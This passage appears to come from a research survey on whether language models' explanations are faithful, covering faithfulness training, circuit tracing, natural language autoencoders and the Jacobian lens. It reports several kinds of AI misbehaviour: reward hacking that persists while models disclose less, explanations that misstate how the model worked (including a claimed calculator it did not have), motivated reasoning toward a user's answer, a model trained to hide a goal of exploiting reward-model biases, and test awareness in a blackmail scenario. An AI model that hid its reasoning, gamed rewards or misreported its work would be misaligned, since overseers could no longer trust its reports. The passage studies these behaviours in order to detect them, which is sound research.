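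Yan and Hewitt also tried a remedy that does not require anyone to know the hack in advance. They showed a language model a sample of outputs with their rewards and asked it to guess what the reward favoured. They then repeated the training with this description in half the prompts, and trained the model to give the resulting responses without seeing the description. The monitor flagged 85% of the hacks, and the reasoning contained statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". But the models still hacked 79% of the time, so the remedy mostly changed what they disclosed. It also caused more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the judging task.

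### Rewarding explanations that support prediction

Other researchers reward faithfulness directly. Mayne and colleagues suggest using their test, whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour, as a training objective. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this in four steps:

1. The model answers a question with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without the hint.
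2. A second language model, the simulator, sees the hinted question with the model's reasoning and answer. It predicts what the model answered without the hint.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the influence of the hint, with up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
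4. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

Step 4 minimises this loss:

loss = −R × log p(faithful) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(unfaithful) + ε)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning together with its answer. The loss falls as p(faithful) rises and as p(unfaithful) falls. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone. The small constant ε keeps the calculation stable.

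The objective discourages the model from hiding the influence of hints, but not from following them. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no.

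In the tests with hints, training raised gpt-oss-120b's combined measure of detections and false alarms by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets. On one of them, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influential hints that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, which matters because a model that attributed every answer to the hint would also have a high detection rate. Prompting for faithful reasoning helped less, and the best prompt left a large Qwen model 25 points behind the trained version.

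Without the rewriting step, reinforcement learning with the same reward took over ten hours to reach the score that rewriting reached in two. It levelled off at around 67% on hints not used in training, compared with 81% for rewriting. It also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133, so faithful reasoning does not have to be longer.

The improvement carried over to new hints and subjects. After training on hinted exam questions, a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. But training barely helped with hints against an option, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. The large Qwen model's score on such hints rose only from 53% to 57%, while its score on hints in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%.

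The method helped much less on ordinary questions without hints. Hase and Potts trained separate models on pairs of related questions, such as which item is the most of something and which is the least. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this was because the models' answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning. On the other two, the advantage from seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3. Accuracy did not improve on the general exam questions. Training models to disclose hints is much easier, perhaps because a hint is a single, obvious influence.

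### Rewarding mentions of what changed the answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, do without a simulator. They insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. For example, a model might say that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report in order to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, it might answer that Jordan wanted the credit. The model then explains its new answer, and the explanation earns

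reward = 1 if (the insertion changed the answer and the explanation mentions it) or (neither is true); otherwise 0

The researchers measure success by the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 50 insertions change the answer and 50 do not. If the explanations mention 40 of the influential insertions and 10 of the others, the average reward is 0.8 and the correlation is 0.6. A model that mentioned every insertion would receive an average reward of 0.5 but a correlation of zero.

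Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, whose correlations started near zero. The correlations rose to 0.536 and 0.404 with inserted words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 with hints about the answer. With hints, the correlation reached up to 0.691 on datasets that the models had not trained on.

These last three figures need checking because the paper reports the same ones for a different experiment. In that experiment, the researchers trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models learned to detect the influence but often still wrote in their explanations that the word had not affected them. Detecting an influence and disclosing it therefore seem to need separate training.

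Transfer between kinds of insertion was weak. When trained only on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.178 on hints. Training on hints did not help it with inserted words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. This is slight evidence that Llama learned a general link between influence and disclosure, but most of what the models learned seems specific to the kind of insertion they trained on.

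The reward can also encourage false explanations, because the researchers recorded only once, before training, which insertions changed the models' answers. After training, an insertion that used to change a model's answer may no longer do so, but the reward still relies on the old record. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the models' decisions shifting to match the old records more closely.

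### Optimising the measure alone

Once developers train a model on a faithfulness test, a good score on that test becomes weaker evidence that its explanations are faithful. If a lending model was rewarded for mentioning professors' opinions, its explanations might mention every such opinion and still omit the influence of postcodes. Hase and Potts found no transfer between training on hints and training on ordinary questions, which suggests this is a real danger.

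A model can also improve its score without making its explanations more useful. Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways this could happen. The models' explanations became shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. This reduces the risk of a false mention but may leave out context that a reader needs. The models did not copy more of the question into their explanations to make sure they mentioned the insertion.

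*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a training objective that rewards a model for reasoning that reduces a reader's uncertainty about its output. The objective requires neither planted hints nor a monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. The objective also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not degraded in this way.

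However, a lending model that wrote "I will refuse this application" before every refusal would score perfectly on such a measure without giving any reason for refusing.

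## Explaining behaviour by tracing internal circuits

Researchers can record and change any of a model's activations, so in principle they can work out how it reached an answer without relying on what it writes about itself. Mechanistic interpretability attempts to do this by describing a network's internal steps in terms people understand. The main obstacle is that the activations are thousands of unlabelled numbers.

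Neurons are the natural things to label. Each is a unit that computes one number, and in a transformer they are in each layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text separately. But many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

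### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the mixed concepts. It takes an activation x and rebuilds it from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

a = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Va + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of a)

The entries of a are the feature strengths, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to reduce the loss. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, the second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the balance between them.

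A layer of the lending model might have only two neurons but represent three features: a missed payment as (1, 0), a low income as (0, 1) and a penalised postcode as (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) could then mean the postcode at strength 1, or a missed payment at 0.6 together with a low income at 0.8. Both readings rebuild the activation exactly, but the strengths add up to 1 for the first and 1.4 for the second, so the loss is lower for the postcode reading. That reading would be wrong for an applicant who had missed a payment and had a low income.

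Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. By mid-2024 they were extracting features from models with billions of weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). But the rebuilt activations lose a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power.

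### From features to a circuit

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations at one layer contain, but not what the model does with them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features imitate the computation of the MLPs. Each feature reads the model's running state at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The loss again penalises both errors and the use of features.

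Substituting these features for the MLPs produces a replacement model. For a given prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" that make up the difference between it and the original model, and copy the original's attention patterns. These steps guarantee that the two models' outputs match, so matching outputs are not evidence that the models work the same way.

They then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

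A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

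The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tested such hypotheses on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", as well as a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This replacement is a form of activation patching, like the Eiffel Tower experiment, but applied to features instead of whole activations.

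These tests have weaknesses. Getting the model to give a synonym instead of an antonym required six times the features' normal activation, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism. Their technique also fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so some of the internal effects agree with the graph by design. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output, which this problem does not affect, as the most important evidence.

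### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku does not add two-digit numbers the way schoolchildren learn to. The graph for 36 + 59 has two main pathways:

- One estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

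Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so together the pathways give 95. The last-digit pathway works like a memorised table, and the model also uses it outside arithmetic exercises. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the same last-digit feature helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, because volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature's label is accurate.

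The researchers also asked Claude how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The first step fits the last-digit pathway fairly well, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which Claude learned to imitate human explanations of addition separately from learning to add.

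Claude described a procedure that it apparently hadn't used, which is a different fault from leaving out a hint. Nisbett and Wilson's participants did much the same when they gave reasons based on general beliefs about why people act. A prediction test wouldn't easily expose Claude's mistake, because carrying the one gives the right answer to every sum.

Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a spring-shaped curve. They propose that the models add by rotating positions on this helix, much as one adds hours on a clock face. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the account of Claude, because a model can represent a number's last digit as a position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers.

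### Faithful and unfaithful reasoning from the inside

The hint test can show that a model's reasoning omits an influence, but not how the influence worked. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to examine this in three cases of written reasoning.

In the first example, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. Its reasoning was faithful, since the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers concluded that it was probably guessing, but could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

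The third case used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Claude's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed Claude working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it gave as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one. Claude still got the right answer when they made the same change in the square-root problem.

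These experiments confirm motivated reasoning more directly than a model's failure to mention a hint could. But the researchers built the examples and had a good idea of what they would find. Their graphs also did not show why Claude used the user's answer at all, because the method treats the attention patterns as fixed.

They obtained a similar result with a model Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal. The model's training data included a fictional study of biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's responses during training. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. One feature that represented the biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts when they removed the conversation format.

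One of the supposed biases favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias-related features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, these features had some influence, but most of the effect came through other paths. Trying to please the reward model therefore explains the verse well but explains only a small part of the chocolate recommendation. Here too, the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

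### How much of a model the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a figure based on judgement rather than measurement. They add that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their published examples come from the successful quarter.

Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for a small 18-layer model. Without the corrections that guarantee a match, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

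Graphs can also miss the most important part of the computation. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" appears to have almost no effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word affects the output mainly by changing the model's attention pattern, an effect the graph leaves out. A graph also shows only active features, so it cannot easily explain why something did not happen, such as why a model failed to refuse a harmful request.

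Researchers have fully explained some much smaller models. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a transformer trained only to add whole numbers, whose entire algorithm the researchers verified. They then placed it inside a larger untrained model and trained the combined model to both add and subtract. The combined model reused much of the addition circuit, which made it easier to verify. Nobody has done anything comparable for a general-purpose language model. Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that it is still unclear whether current methods are adequate for the most important safety problems.

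### When several circuits fit

Suppose a lending model registers a penalised postcode in two parts of its network, A and B, and refuses the application if either is active. One researcher switches off B, sees that the model still refuses, and reports that A is the mechanism. Another switches off A and reports that B is the mechanism. Each has found a circuit that reproduces every decision. An engineer who trusted the first report and removed A would find that the model still penalised the postcode, because B was still active.

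*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a system with this structure to show that such results can be unidentifiable, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation. It scores an explanation e by its average error over a set of questions about the model:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, answer that e predicts)

Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. If we compare only the model's decisions for each applicant, "A", "B" and "A and B" all have zero error. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose between A and B, because they are equally simple.

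More tests can show which explanation is right. If a researcher activates A alone for an applicant from an ordinary postcode, the model refuses her. The explanation "B" predicts approval, so it is wrong, and activating B alone rules out "A" in the same way. Only "A and B", the explanation that names both components, fits both results. This is a reason to test circuits by setting components to new values, as activation patching does, as well as by removing them.

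In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the possible explanations. The paper cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who searched very small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even among the smallest accurate circuits. It also cites evidence that large models compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes the lending example plausible. A good score under patching does not rule out a rival explanation that scores equally well.

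The suppression and swapping experiments on Claude's addition are strong evidence that the features influence the answer, but weaker evidence that the model has no other way of reaching it, such as some version of carrying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits the evidence instead of picking one.

### Structure in untrained networks

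The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. The researchers had run very many statistical tests without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

Interpretability methods can produce similar errors. Besides the saliency maps that persisted when weights were randomised, the paper cites Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders produce seemingly meaningful features from transformers with random weights, and Sutter and colleagues, who obtained causal explanations of random networks. If a method finds mechanisms in untrained networks, its results cannot support the claim that a trained model learned one.

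The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05 only if none of them matches the trained one.

The researchers tried this on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised versions.

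The other layers can still contain such information. The word "terrible" identifies a bad review before the model has processed it, and random layers preserve some of that information. Comparing trained layers with random ones separates what the model computes from what was already in its input. In a third experiment, which predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, the initial representations of the names already explained about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added some geographical structure.

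Researchers can usually run such checks with few resources, so omitting them is hard to justify. But outperforming random networks is a weak test, by the paper's own account. In the lending example, "A" and "B" would both pass easily despite being incomplete.

### The case that neurons are already legible

Many of the problems with attribution graphs come from studying a replacement model, which researchers need only if the original neurons are unreadable. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original neurons are mostly readable. He helped produce the early evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it.

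Part of Cammarata's case comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with more recent design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is evidence against the theory that lack of space forces networks to mix unrelated concepts, which predicts that the small versions would be the most confusing.

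He thinks most neurons that appear to have unrelated functions started with a single function that later expanded. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata's preliminary audit covers the language model Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the 2023 figure counts the 5,203 of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 for which a short explanation captured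 over half of the variation in activation. Cammarata's estimate depends on where he draws the line between one job and two, and on how many weak activations he ignores. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact numbers.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea more carefully on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they tested raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used these to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time, although passages that activate a neuron are fairly easy to tell from random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description.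 This undid 73% of the damage they considered recoverable. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first experiment on 23 models and measured how many neurons each needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have far more neurons, so the largest needed about 20 times as many for each token. Even if every one of them is legible, a full explanation of a single token gets longer as models grow.

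Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition would cause too much interference among MLP neurons, but still expects it in the residual stream, which carries information between layers. If so, researchers could interpret the neurons directly but would still have trouble following the information passing between layers.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because describing what a neuron responds to is much easier than explaining how thousands of neurons produce an answer. A researcher could correctly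 label a lending model's neurons for postcodes and refusals without knowing whether the postcode caused a particular refusal.

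## Translating internal states into words

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs leave researchers with thousands of features to label and connections to interpret. It would be simpler to have a language model read an activation and describe it in ordinary sentences, and several methods now do something like this. Their descriptions are much easier to read than a graph, but researchers still have to find out whether they are faithful or merely plausible.

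### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave the method its name in 2025. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes how it works. The oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study, and its prompt contains a question and a placeholder token. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation h to the oracle's own state r at the placeholder:

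new state = r + ‖r‖ × h ÷ ‖h‖

Here ‖r‖ is the length of the vector r, so the added activation keeps its direction but is scaled to that length. The oracle then generates its answer token by token.

Researchers train the oracle on questions with known answers. For example, they might give the model under study a hidden instruction to talk about quantum mechanics. They then take an activation from the conversation, ask the oracle what the model will discuss, and train it to answer correctly. In other training tasks, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts the words just before or after the point where the activation was taken.

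Researchers get these answers from the instruction or the text. Because they do not know why a lending model refused an applicant, they cannot train an oracle on such cases and must hope that its other training carries over.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. Their use of a single narrow dataset probably made both faults worse. An oracle can also guess its answer from the question. If someone asks whether an activation represents the applicant's postcode, "yes" may sound plausible whatever the activation contains.

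### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced a method in May 2026 that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, under 500 tokens long.
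- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation.

Training reduces the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

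Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.70.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. For a warm start, the researchers cut off texts at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of the text a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce Opus's list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. After this training, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Opus is given only the text, so its lists are guesses about what the activation represents.

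Next, reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser to generate more accurate descriptions. It generates several for each activation, and a description earns a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. The reconstructor is trained on the new descriptions at the same time. A penalty discourages large changes in how the verbaliser writes. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance for three Claude models.

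The loss does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while the score went up. The finished NLAs do not seem to rely on a hidden code, since paraphrasing their descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

### Changing a planned rhyme

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, mentioned a rabbit several times. The description also contained invented details, such as a quotation about a white jacket.

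To test whether the model had really planned the rhyme, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

steered activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

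The number α sets the steering strength. At 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme.

This is good evidence for the part of the description about the rabbit, but not for the rest. The steering may also have made the model more likely to write "mouse" without changing any plan. Another experiment is less open to that objection. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered in the same way, the model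 gave odd numbers much more often. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured confabulation by having another Claude model pick out and check the claims about the input text in each description. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. In one case the NLA correctly described a text as being about Korean historical records but wrongly added that it referred to a particular chronicle. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so deleting claims is a weak way to check any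 single one.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, even as reconstruction improved. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model was planning.

The loss rewards a description when it helps the reconstructor recover the right activation, and a false detail on the right topic can help with that. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the score therefore measures whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, but doesn't measure whether the description is faithful.

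Even a high reconstruction score cannot guarantee that a verbaliser's words will tell a reader the truth. For example, a lending model's verbaliser might write "low income" whenever the activation represented a penalised postcode, and "penalised postcode" whenever it represented a low income. The reconstructor could learn to reverse the swap, leaving the score as high as before, but an auditor who took the words in their ordinary sense would be wrong every time. Denamganaï proves that any consistent relabelling of this kind leaves every reconstruction score unchanged. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which an NLA whose warm start used implausible claims reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard one, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

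One way to look for a private code is to score descriptions with a reconstructor that did not train alongside the verbaliser, a comparison that *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes. But descriptions can mislead without one. Denamganaï tested this with NLAs for two open models, using 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. A text generator produced a true account of each conversation, along with false accounts that changed one or two details. A language model then ranked the accounts after reading an NLA's description of an activation from the conversation. The measure was

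gain = (score − score with shuffled descriptions) ÷ (perfect score − score with shuffled descriptions)

The gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when the judge read the conversation itself. An activation oracle did little better than the NLA, at 19%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, so they seem to convey the topic better than the details.

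An NLA would be more useful for learning whether a hint changed the model's answer than for checking a conversation people can already read. Denamganaï found that a simple classifier could detect such a change from both models' activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of that information.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on another model, Qwen3-8B. Their NLAs stopped getting better at detecting a hint's influence after the first fifth of training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have answered. Denamganaï's classifier is evidence against that explanation, at least for the two models it covered. With further training, Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs even got worse at identifying the technique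 behind a mathematical answer, or the period in which a book was written, while reconstruction kept improving.

Their results also include the best evidence that NLAs can recover something useful. Qwen3-8B judged a blogger's age, a book's period and a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This held for almost every wording of the question. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the descriptions' false claims about the text by adding a short final stage of training in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward ignored claims about the model's internal state because Opus could not check them, so those claims may be no more accurate than before.

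### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

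Nobody can check this against the model's actual beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should make a model more or less likely to recognise a test, and looked for matching changes in the NLA descriptions. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test:

- On 10 of 16 sets of test questions, they counted more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of these 10, the model never mentioned being tested in its own text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.
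- Steering the model's activations towards a representation of being tested raised the rate on all six test sets they tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate.
- Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it the same on all eleven test sets, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Together these results make it likely that the descriptions reflect something in the model. The percentages are less meaningful because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. In the blackmail test, the NLA also detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it. Some of the descriptions counted as awareness referred only to a task matching the format of SWE-bench, which a model can recognise without representing that someone is testing it.

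### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model and investigated its behaviour. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known biases.

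According to Anthropic, agents without access to the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that attributed this to known reward-model biases. The NLA's own training text did not include the fictional study from which the model learned about these biases, although the NLA started as a copy of the model.

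The agents still failed at least 85% of the time, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. The researchers also placed it at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model biases. An NLA at a later layer produced text about individual biases but not about the general idea. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

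An NLA can be more useful as a source of ideas that researchers then check in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Well before the reply began, NLA descriptions referred to Russian as if it were the user's first language. This led researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

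*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. For most of the models tested, this revealed a secret word the model had learned to conceal.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens about each activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

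### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, needs much less compute because it does not use a second language model. It produces a list of words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents it as an improvement on the logit lens, an older method that treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the final layer and lists the most likely next tokens.

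That shortcut works poorly in earlier layers, where the same numbers can mean something different. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring how a small change in each number of an activation affects each number in the final layer. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. The effects depend on the text, so the researchers average them over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ of ∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t

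Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final state at the same position or a later one. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one prompt and keeps the activation's general tendency to make the model write certain words. The readout is

readout = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

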